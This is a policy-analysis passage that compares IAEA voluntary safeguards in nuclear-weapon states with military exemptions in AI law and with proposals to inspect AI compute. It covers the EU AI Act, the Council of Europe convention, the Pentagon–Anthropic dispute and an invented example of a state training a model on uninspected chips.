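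These legal differences had no practical effect that year. The IAEA made no extra visits under the protocols in any of the five states, compared with 33 in Iran.

### Did the offers bring countries into the treaty?

Italy signed the NPT in January 1969, West Germany in November 1969 and Japan in February 1970. Italy and West Germany ratified it in May 1975, and Japan in June 1976. The first voluntary offer agreement, Britain's, took effect only in August 1978. Any influence the offers had on these three countries must have come from the promise of inspections, because the IAEA had not yet inspected anything under the agreements.

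Von Baeckmann had no doubt that the offers contributed significantly to the acceptance of safeguards. His example is a paragraph in the declaration West Germany made when it signed the treaty, and he cites nothing similar from Italy or Japan. The paragraph is evidence that the offers mattered to West Germany, but not that it would have stayed out of the treaty without them. Willy Brandt, who had praised the American offer as foreign minister, was chancellor by then and had a separate reason to sign, because he wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc.

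The offers probably helped by removing an objection that the treaty's critics could easily make in public, but the offers could not settle West Germany's larger objections.

There is less evidence that the inspections themselves persuaded anyone. In 1988, ten years after the British agreement took effect, von Baeckmann conceded that the spread of safeguards to the remaining states had stagnated during that decade. This is only weak evidence against the offers, since holdouts such as India and Israel had military reasons for staying outside the treaty.

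### An unequal burden

Whether the burden is equal is easier to check, because the IAEA estimates how much of its regular budget it spends on safeguards in each state. For 2019 it gave these figures:

| State | Estimated cost (million euros) |
| --- | --- |
| Japan | 20.3 |
| Germany | 6.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2.2 |
| France | 1.4 |
| Italy | 0.9 |
| China | 0.8 |
| United States and Russia | 0 (extra contributions covered the cost) |

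The IAEA spent more than four times as much in Germany as in France, although Germany had seven power reactors running that year and France had 58. Germany's closed reactors explain some of the gap, because reactors stay under safeguards until the IAEA confirms that they are fully decommissioned. The figures also leave out Euratom's inspections and the companies' own costs. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with a promise of equal treatment.

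The inequality may matter little commercially. The NRC estimated that compliance would cost about $225,000 a year for an American plant that only sends accounts. Hosting inspectors would add to that, but probably not enough to decide who wins a large fuel contract.

The IAEA itself no longer seems to give much weight to commercial equality. In 1988 von Baeckmann's principles for selecting facilities included sensitivity to international competition and rotation among similar plants. The IAEA mentioned neither in its statement for 2023. It said that it considers whether inspecting a facility would:

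- meet a legal obligation under another agreement
- provide useful experience with new methods or equipment
- save money by checking material before it goes to a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement

The IAEA gave these as examples, so it may also consider competition. But none of the examples concerns the problem that the 1967 offers were meant to solve.

### Reading the yearly conclusion

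Every year the IAEA publishes a conclusion about each group of states. The conclusions for 2023 sound alike but cover very different things.

| States | What the IAEA concluded had stayed in peaceful use |
| --- | --- |
| 74 states with a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, where the IAEA had finished its evaluation | All nuclear material |
| 107 other states with a comprehensive agreement | Declared nuclear material |
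| India, Israel and Pakistan | The material, facilities and other items under safeguards |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | Material under safeguards in selected facilities, unless the state had withdrawn it as its agreement allows |

The IAEA's conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states covers only the selected facilities, and the agency has noted that it does not have access to all the nuclear facilities in these countries. Even at a selected facility, the conclusion allows for material that "had been withdrawn", so the IAEA could report the same conclusion whether the government left all its plutonium there or gave notice and took almost all of it for warheads.

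The IAEA has made part of the wording more precise. For 2019 it reported no sign of "diversion" of the inspected material, a term that normally means taking material from peaceful use for weapons. For 2023 it reported no sign of "undeclared withdrawal", which is closer to what inspectors in these states check.

The conclusion does not identify the states that withdrew material from the selected facilities, but the background text published with it lists states that did not. For 2019 the IAEA listed France, Russia, Britain and the United States, which leaves China. For 2023 it listed only France, Russia and Britain. The obvious reading is that China withdrew material in both years and the United States did so in 2023.

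The IAEA gave no quantities, destinations or reasons, and the withdrawals may have been routine. Under China's agreement, enriched uranium could leave safeguards simply by moving from the inspected enrichment plant to a fuel factory the IAEA had not selected. The American withdrawal may have been plutonium leaving the K-Area store for dilution. These are guesses, because China and the United States, unlike Britain, do not publish yearly lists of withdrawals.

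Britain's own list of withdrawals for 2023 includes 472.5 kg of depleted uranium. The IAEA reported no British withdrawals that year, but it was referring only to selected facilities, and the uranium evidently came from elsewhere. A reader who relied on the IAEA's statement alone could easily conclude that Britain had withdrawn nothing.

The strength of the assurance also depends on how much inspectors do. In 2019 they spent 392 person-days in the five states, 288 at enrichment plants and only 102 at the stores and the reprocessing and fuel plants, which held most or all of the 87 tonnes of plutonium. Seals and cameras must therefore provide much of the assurance about the plutonium. The inspectors visited Russia once and did not inspect the one power reactor they had selected.

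By comparison, inspectors spent 476 person-days in India, Israel and Pakistan, where only five significant quantities of plutonium outside used fuel were under safeguards. The agreements with those countries oblige the IAEA to safeguard every listed item, so it has much less freedom to cut back on inspections.

### No limit on weapons

The five states never promised in these agreements to limit their weapons, and the IAEA's yearly conclusion does not show whether a government is building more of them. The IAEA reached the same basic conclusion about China for 2019 and 2023, although China's arsenal grew considerably in between. Inspectors at China's selected facilities had no reason to conclude anything different. At the end of 2019, the selected facilities in the five states held no highly enriched uranium outside used fuel, so the IAEA was not checking any of the uranium most useful for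 warheads.

Von Baeckmann thought inspections of every civil plant would become useful if the nuclear powers reduced their arsenals. But even these inspections would not stop a government from using its right of withdrawal, and they would not help against a country that already had enough military material or had plants dedicated to making more.

### Why the IAEA selects so few

Hibbs argues that the IAEA usually learns little or nothing of value from inspecting one more plant in a nuclear-weapon state while many other civil plants remain uninspected. Most of the benefit comes when inspectors cover all of them, which would be very expensive. A modest increase in inspections is therefore hard to justify on security grounds, even to people who would like full coverage.

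The IAEA's priorities also work against more inspections in the five states. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), its analysts identify the routes by which a state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon and estimate how long each would take, counting two years or less as near term. Inspectors put more effort into short routes and those involving sensitive material, such as separated plutonium. This analysis makes sense for a country that might build its first bomb, but not for one that already has hundreds. The IAEA refined the method first for states without nuclear weapons and will assess later whether to use it in the five.

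The IAEA is also short of money. In 2023 it had a regular budget of about €162 million for verification and spent all but €64,000 of it. Its funds have not kept pace with the growth in nuclear material and facilities it has to check. In 2019 it spent €18.2 million of the regular budget on Iran alone, about four times as much as on the five nuclear-weapon states together. While an inspector is at an American power station, the IAEA can't send that inspector to a country where it suspects undeclared work.

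Hibbs repeatedly asked about the IAEA's policy on additional safeguards in nuclear-weapon states during Mohamed ElBaradei's three terms as head of the agency, which ended in 2009. He was always told that the IAEA would add them only if there was a specific benefit or a member state would pay.

Other countries' demands explain several of the selections. Hibbs states that Russia's supply agreement required inspection of one of the two enrichment plants it had supplied to China, which the evidence about Hanzhong only suggested. He also reports that some foreign customers' contracts with the French and British reprocessing plants required safeguards on plutonium. Suppliers and customers with something to withhold seem to have influenced the IAEA's choices more than the number of facilities on any eligible list did.

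The United States has sometimes paid for its own inspections, including checks on the dilution of highly enriched uranium. This leaves the IAEA more money for other work but makes it more dependent on a country it is inspecting. In 2019 the United States provided about two-thirds of all extra contributions for safeguards. At a 2013 IAEA board meeting, one governor objected that such funding challenged the "principles of impartiality and independence".

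### The case for spending more

One benefit is that inspectors get practice at complex plants. At the British enrichment plant, IAEA staff developed a measurement to check that pipes carrying uranium gas contained no highly enriched uranium, using an instrument that gave only a yes or no answer. Inspectors can use what they learn in one country at similar plants elsewhere, which is a good reason to inspect a few advanced facilities, though not several hundred.

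Inspections in an exporting country can also save work in the importing one. If inspectors measure and seal a container of fuel before it leaves a French factory, their colleagues in Japan may only need to check the seal. This is a stronger argument for inspecting in France than a general appeal to fairness, because the IAEA can easily compare the cost of the French visit with the time it saves in Japan.

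The largest benefit would come if governments agreed to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. President Bill Clinton proposed such a treaty in 1993. Inspectors would then have to show that enrichment and reprocessing plants in countries with nuclear weapons were not supplying weapons programmes, which would almost certainly require visiting more than ten facilities.

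The US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1996 that safeguarding all the nuclear material at about 875 locations in the five nuclear-weapon states and in India, Israel and Pakistan would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year. The IAEA then needed 8,200 for all its existing work. By 2013 people in Vienna were telling Hibbs that verifying the ban might cost about three times the safeguards budget of the time, or more than $300 million a year. New methods could reduce the cost, and so could focusing inspections on the enrichment and reprocessing plants.

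Inspections could sensibly start with new enrichment and reprocessing plants, because inspectors find it easier to understand a plant and install their equipment during construction than after it has handled radioactive material for years. Governments could gain this advantage without inspecting every old power reactor. But they would be paying now to prepare for a ban they might never agree on.

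### The dispute over fairness

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has long demanded full safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states because its members consider the present rules discriminatory.

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and some of these conferences have partly supported the demand. In 1985 the members welcomed the four offers then in force and recommended studying whether inspections could extend to more civil facilities. In 2010 they called by consensus for wider safeguards in the five states, but only in "the most economic and practical way possible" and subject to the IAEA's resources. They put off comprehensive safeguards for all states until the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. Hibbs thinks the text contained these qualifications because it needed the consent of the nuclear-weapon states.

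At the 2013 board meeting, the governor who had objected to outside funding also asked the five states to expand their offers, especially for enrichment and reprocessing plants. They have not met that request. The IAEA's effort in these states also fell from about 900 person-days in 1986, when only four of them had agreements, to 392 in 2019, when all five did. Remote monitoring may explain some of the fall, but the number of selected facilities hardly changed, even though the conferences had asked for wider safeguards.

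European governments prioritized other problems at the 2026 review conference and afterwards. A joint working paper presented there called for more countries to adopt comprehensive agreements and additional protocols. In June, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) described these as the current standard of verification under the treaty and expressed grave concern that the IAEA could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium. It did not ask the nuclear-weapon states to open more facilities.

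The main replies to the Non-Aligned Movement are that the offers are voluntary, that money is limited, and that safeguards are meant to stop additional countries from getting the bomb. Hibbs adds that more inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states would probably not persuade the countries now resisting other non-proliferation measures to accept them, because most developing countries care more about disarmament.

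The arguments about money and priorities are reasonable objections to inspecting hundreds more plants, but they are a much weaker defence of the right to withdraw material from safeguards, because giving up that right would require no more inspectors. A nuclear-weapon state could promise to keep whatever the IAEA inspects under safeguards permanently, much as India did for its listed reactors. None of the five has written such a promise into its voluntary offer agreement.

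## AI rules and proposals that leave out military and state systems

AI law already separates civil from military uses, as the nuclear agreements do. The European Union and the Council of Europe exempt military and national security uses from their AI rules, and the United Nations restricts its new AI panel to non-military questions. Proposals for international AI inspections differ on whether to exempt governments' own systems. Civil and military uses are hard to separate in practice because American soldiers and intelligence analysts use models from the same few companies that serve the public.

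### What the existing exclusions cover

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to their risk. Its main exclusion is in Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The Act does not apply to AI systems insofar as they are sold, installed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers a contractor running a targeting system for an army as well as the army itself.

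Recital 24 is an explanatory passage that guides interpretation of the Act but is not binding. According to DATUREX's *Recital 24*, the exclusion applies if, and insofar as, a system has a military, defence or security purpose. Civilian use therefore does not bring the whole system under the Act, although the word "exclusively" might suggest that it does. A company that sells one system for both civilian and military purposes must make it comply with the Act, but the army's own use of it stays exempt. If a hospital or a police force takes over a military system, that new use comes under the Act.

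The hardest boundary to draw is between national security, which the Act exempts, and public security, which it mostly does not. Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, argues that the two are difficult to tell apart and that the Act does too little to resolve this. For example, a system that searches camera footage for a suspected bomber could serve both the police and an intelligence service.

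The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Act still excluded defence entirely that September, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The convention treats national security and defence differently, according to clauses quoted by the cybersecurity news site SecurityWeek. A state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although it may choose to. National defence is outside the convention altogether, so a state cannot choose to apply it there.

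Governments that use the security exemption must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions, according to the European Commission's *COM(2025)265* (2025). But other parties would have little way to check this if a state left its intelligence service outside the convention. The convention also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very large civilian model, and the convention would not apply until the model was ready for use.

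Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a blanket exemption. It points out that the convention's explanatory report, like the EU Act, extends the exemption to any type of entity. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law as saying the convention was so broad and had so many caveats that it raised serious questions about whether anyone could enforce it effectively.

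Suppose a company sells the same model to four customers. The two laws would treat them as follows.

| Customer | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bank assessing loans | Covered | Covered, but each state decides how to apply the convention to private firms |
| A police force investigating a burglary | Covered | Covered |
| An intelligence service | Excluded | The state may leave it out |
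| An army | Excluded | Excluded |

Both laws exempt certain uses of AI, whereas the nuclear agreements mostly exempt certain places. The American list of sites eligible for inspection includes or excludes a whole power reactor, even if the reactor also makes tritium for warheads. Under the AI laws, the same server could be covered while it processes a bank's request and exempt a second later while it processes the army's.

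In August 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to set up a scientific panel of forty experts to assess evidence on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss policy. Both are limited to the non-military domain, and neither can inspect anything. The panel could study how a commercial model affects employment, but not how an army uses the same model to choose targets. Governments discuss military AI elsewhere, including in long-running talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons.

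### How proposals for inspection treat governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an arrangement that would exclude military AI from the start. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country's regulators enforced agreed minimum standards. The regulators would oversee the companies. Certified countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling them AI chips.

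One model for the proposal was the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits national aviation authorities under a treaty that does not apply to military aircraft. International officials would likewise not inspect military data centres. The proposal is now mostly of historical interest. It appeared the year before American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model Claude, when a purely civilian AI industry was easier to imagine.

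Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases oversight on the amount of compute used, not on whether the purpose is civilian. He focuses on the largest training runs, which at the time meant those above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. He likes the nuclear comparison partly because the chip industry is so concentrated. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while export-controlled nuclear-related goods have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

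Belfield would begin with national rules. Companies would notify their government before a large training run and assess its risks, and auditors would later receive reports from the biggest data centres. In one method he describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips without learning anything about what they are computing. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

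An International AI Agency would then grow up around these national rules in five phases:

1. Run the first evaluations of advanced models.
2. Develop the network of government AI safety institutes.
3. Agree safeguards at international AI summits.
4. Monitor whether countries comply.
5. Try out audits and inspections of data centres.

A separate chips agreement would give countries a reason to accept this, because those without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. India made a similar bargain, in which its access to foreign uranium and reactors depended on inspection.

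Belfield wants governments to be sure that nobody is carrying out secret training runs, which would have to include military ones. But the national rules he builds on apply to companies, and he expects international governance to concentrate on five to ten of the largest. A defence ministry that trained a model in its own data centre would not be among them. In January 2025, President Trump also revoked one of those national rules, an American executive order that required companies to report large training runs.

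The agreement proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would not exempt governments. Scher and Abecassis's team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers AI much smarter than humans a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The team estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, so the agreement would forbid anyone to repeat that run.

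To enforce the limits, the agreement would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 16 chips manage

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second,

or about 2 × 10²³ in a year. An unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size would therefore need about five years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴, but only about 18 days to reach 10²², the level at which training requires approval.

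The limit depends on the number of chips, whoever owns them, so an army with 17 H100s in one place would have to put them in a monitored facility or split them up. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later replace some visits. A technical body would coordinate the checks. The United States and China would also look for violations themselves, using intelligence, power consumption data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

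| Proposal | Who inspects | What they inspect | Military sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trager and colleagues | An international organisation, with national regulators overseeing companies | Countries' civilian AI regulation | Outside |
| Belfield | National regulators and auditors, later an international agency | Large training runs and data centres | No route to inspection through rules that apply only to companies |
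| Scher and colleagues | A technical body, plus the United States and China | All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Included |

The third proposal would require far more of the nuclear-weapon states than any of their voluntary offers did. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections might leak sensitive information and that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They also warn that better algorithms could weaken the agreement, since a developer could train a more capable model with the same compute.

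### Company models in military systems

In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the American news outlet The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including "warfighting", logistics, military intelligence and automated decision-making. The prototypes became the basis of AI tools on the department's classified networks.

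*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department also provides commercial models for unclassified work through a platform called GenAI.mil. Other commercial models run inside Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said military users had compared newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok there.

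The military versions can be less useful than the commercial ones. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home, on a personal subscription, was worth four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build AI agents or connect the tool to email. States keep their most advanced nuclear plants and designs to themselves, but in this case a member of the public could buy a more useful AI tool than a defence official had at work.

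Some differences between the civilian and government versions of an AI model are deliberate. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares ordinary Claude with Claude Gov, the version that national security agencies have used since March 2025. Ordinary Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

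Civilian agencies have also used the commercial version. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial model. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. An inspector would have to decide whether a government department using a commercial model was running state AI or was a customer.

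Commercial and military AI are also mixed in China. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military tenders had named DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a military laboratory can download and run a model without a contract or the company's knowledge.

### Shared computing and a national project

Governments also rent much of their computing. Since December 2022 the Department of Defense has bought cloud services, some of them for classified work, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a joint contract. In November 2025 Amazon announced it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for American government customers. Amazon would own the data centres, but under the definitions used for nuclear-style inspection, any capacity reserved for intelligence work would count as state AI.

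Ownership can also be mixed when companies build on government land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites where it wanted companies to build AI data centres. One was Savannah River, which also extracts tritium for warheads.

Some proposals would go further and bring the most advanced work into one project. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the Department of Energy's laboratories and supercomputers, together with private companies' technology, for scientific research. The mission is much narrower than the commission's proposal, and companies still train their own models.

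Belfield prefers a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. It would start with a pilot project, then absorb the remaining large projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that this would be more legitimate and secure than leaving the work to technology companies or a single country. It would also leave very little cutting-edge commercial AI to inspect, unless the agreement covered the partnership itself.

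### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, began over how far a company could restrict the military's use of its model. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department had not treated these limits as a security risk. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

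In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered that every contract for AI services include such a term. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated how much AI could do with surveillance data. The department replied that it had to be able to use defence software for any lawful purpose.

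On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since a supply-chain risk designation implies that Claude endangers the national security it would be compelled to serve.

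Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth made a formal finding of risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department then allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Michael said that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models by 10 September, and that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

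Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had used two laws. On 27 August the federal court in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government had first justified its assessment by claiming that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude inside military systems. It later retreated from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

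A month later, on 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. At the hearing in May, both judges in the eventual majority had worried about how unpredictable the model was. One of them, Neomi Rao, called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry would apply equally to the models that replaced Claude.

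On 13 October Anthropic asked all the appeals court's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

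Neither side in the case disputed that the limits on the department's use of Claude were purely contractual. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic could not enforce them technically and had no direct view of how the department used its model. An inspector with full access to Anthropic's offices could have read the contract and examined Claude Gov, but could not have learned there what the military was doing with it.

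The threat to use the Defense Production Act resembles a nuclear-weapon state's right to withdraw civil plutonium from inspection by giving notice. Hegseth proposed to obtain a commercial model for military use on the government's terms, without building one. He did not carry out the threat, so no court has decided whether the law would have allowed it.

The department replaced Claude with other companies' models, so removing Anthropic did not separate commercial from state AI. It wanted several suppliers so that it could change models as the industry advanced.

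### What governments say about inspection

The Trump administration has rejected international control of civilian as well as military AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. He repeated the objection at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. That month, the United States also voted against appointing the UN panel's members, although the panel has no power to inspect anything and is not allowed to study military AI.

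Trump proposed using AI for verification in his September 2025 speech to the General Assembly. The AI system would help enforce the treaty banning biological weapons, but the plan did not include any inspection of the AI itself.

Chinese leaders have been more favourable to international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China has long said that the UN should have the main role in governing AI. Li's proposal aimed to coordinate rules and share the technology more widely, but it did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centres, civilian or military.

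At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration on the responsible use of AI in war. The United States and China did not, even though the declaration was not binding and provided for no inspections.

European lawmakers have given the fullest legal defence of a military exemption. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, they cite the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to member states, and argue that public international law is a better place for rules on military AI. Little international law on military AI exists yet. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to agree by 2026 on a binding treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Such a treaty would not cover the intelligence and logistics work for which the Pentagon already buys commercial models.

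## Would inspecting companies but not the state be credible?

Whether an agreement to inspect only companies would be credible depends on what it promised. It might promise that companies in rival countries face equal checks, that rivals get a warning when a government takes over commercial AI, or that no country builds AI beyond an agreed limit. The inspections could largely deliver equal checks and give a partial warning. They could not enforce a limit on countries, because a government could exceed it in its own data centres without breaking the inspection rules.

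### Equal checks on companies

The nuclear offers of 1967 promised little more than equal treatment, but that promise would be useful in AI. Governments might refuse to regulate their own companies unless they can see rival governments doing the same, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Without entering military sites, inspectors could show each government that the other's companies were following the rules.

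Inspections of companies could also reach most of the industry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks who owns AI chips, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Projects backed by governments outside the United States accounted for about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales that year, but Epoch AI thinks companies own most of these too. With so few large owners, inspectors could visit all of them, whereas the IAEA chooses only a handful of sites in nuclear-weapon states. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) roughly estimated that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than governments already accept for nuclear safeguards.

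The main objection is that a government could use its exemption to help a favoured company. Suppose the agreement requires safety tests before any large training run. A company with a defence contract could avoid the tests by training its model in a government data centre, and later sell a civilian version. Its foreign competitor would have to wait for the tests. The agreement could reduce this advantage by covering every model a company sells, wherever it was trained. But inspectors could test only the finished model, and would have to rely on the company's account of how it was made.

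AI companies also have more to lose from a leak than nuclear companies did in 1967, when American officials could tell the West Germans that most of what an inspector might learn was in the open literature. Leading AI companies keep their model weights and training methods secret, and a dishonest inspector who copied the weights would have the whole product. Equal checks would therefore require inspection methods that protect these secrets, even if inspectors visited no government sites.

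### Plutonium, chips and weights

Nuclear inspectors can rely on the fact that if a government takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the store has 8 kg less. But a government could take an AI model's weights by copying them. The company would still have every weight, so an inspector who checked its files afterwards would find nothing missing. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could send to a military data centre in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

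Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them, record their serial numbers and check that they are still in the building. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI training with uranium enrichment but calls the analogy inexact, because chips carry out the process and are not the material it changes. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Its owner can use it for military and commercial work on the same day without moving it. Chips are also not radioactive, which makes them harder than nuclear material to detect at a border.

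| | Plutonium | AI chips | Model weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What inspectors can measure | Mass and isotopes | Number, type and location | Whether a file matches a declared model |
| What is left after the state takes some | Less plutonium | Fewer chips, or fewer hours for customers | The same weights |
| What happens if the state gives it back | The state no longer has it | The state keeps any model it trained | The state can keep a copy |

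The last row matters for temporary withdrawals. Most of the material Britain now withdraws is shielding that is later returned, so the military doesn't keep it. But a government that borrowed 100,000 chips for three months could return them all and keep the model it had trained on them.

Inspectors would also find it harder to judge how dangerous a model is than to judge a sample of uranium, whose enrichment they can measure directly. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), AI capabilities have no equivalent measurement, because tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. This is one reason most proposals for AI inspection call for measuring the compute that goes into a model.

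### An invented training run

The following example is invented. A government owns 100,000 chips that no inspector may visit. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the compute a customer has used is the chips' peak speed multiplied by their utilisation, the time they ran and their number. The government's cluster therefore performs

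100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

The government wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times Belfield's threshold for the largest runs and 500 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. This takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 145 days. If the government moves another 100,000 chips over from inspected commercial data centres, it can finish in half the time.

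| Chips used | Time to finish |
| --- | --- |
| 100,000 state chips throughout | 145 days |
| 100,000 more after the first 45 days | 95 days |
| 100,000 more from the start | 72 days |

These times assume that the larger cluster works as efficiently as the smaller one, which may be optimistic.

If the government uses only its own chips, inspectors find nothing wrong at the companies, because nothing has changed there. If it takes 100,000 chips from the companies, the inspectors find them missing and, under rules like those in the nuclear agreements, receive notice that the government has withdrawn them. The government has complied with the agreement in both cases.

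Even the larger cluster would hold only a small share of the world's advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million. Inspectors could account for 99 per cent of these and still miss the 200,000 used for this run, so the share of chips under inspection is a poor measure of what an agreement achieves.

### What inspectors could establish at a company

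*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a company did the computing it declared, that this computing followed the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. A cheat will look for the weakest check, so the system is about as strong as that check. Exempting the state removes all four checks from its data centres.

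A company could satisfy inspectors by showing how it used its chips, so that too few unexplained hours remain for a violation. The invented run needs about 347 million chip-hours. A company with a million chips has 3.48 billion chip-hours in the same 145 days, so inspectors would have to confirm how it used more than 90 per cent of them before they could rule out such a run. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and warn that it gets harder as developers learn to spread one training run over many small data centres.

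Inspectors could check the declared hours by re-running a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. This would be strong evidence, but it requires access to the company's code and weights, and the trusted data centre would be hard to set up.

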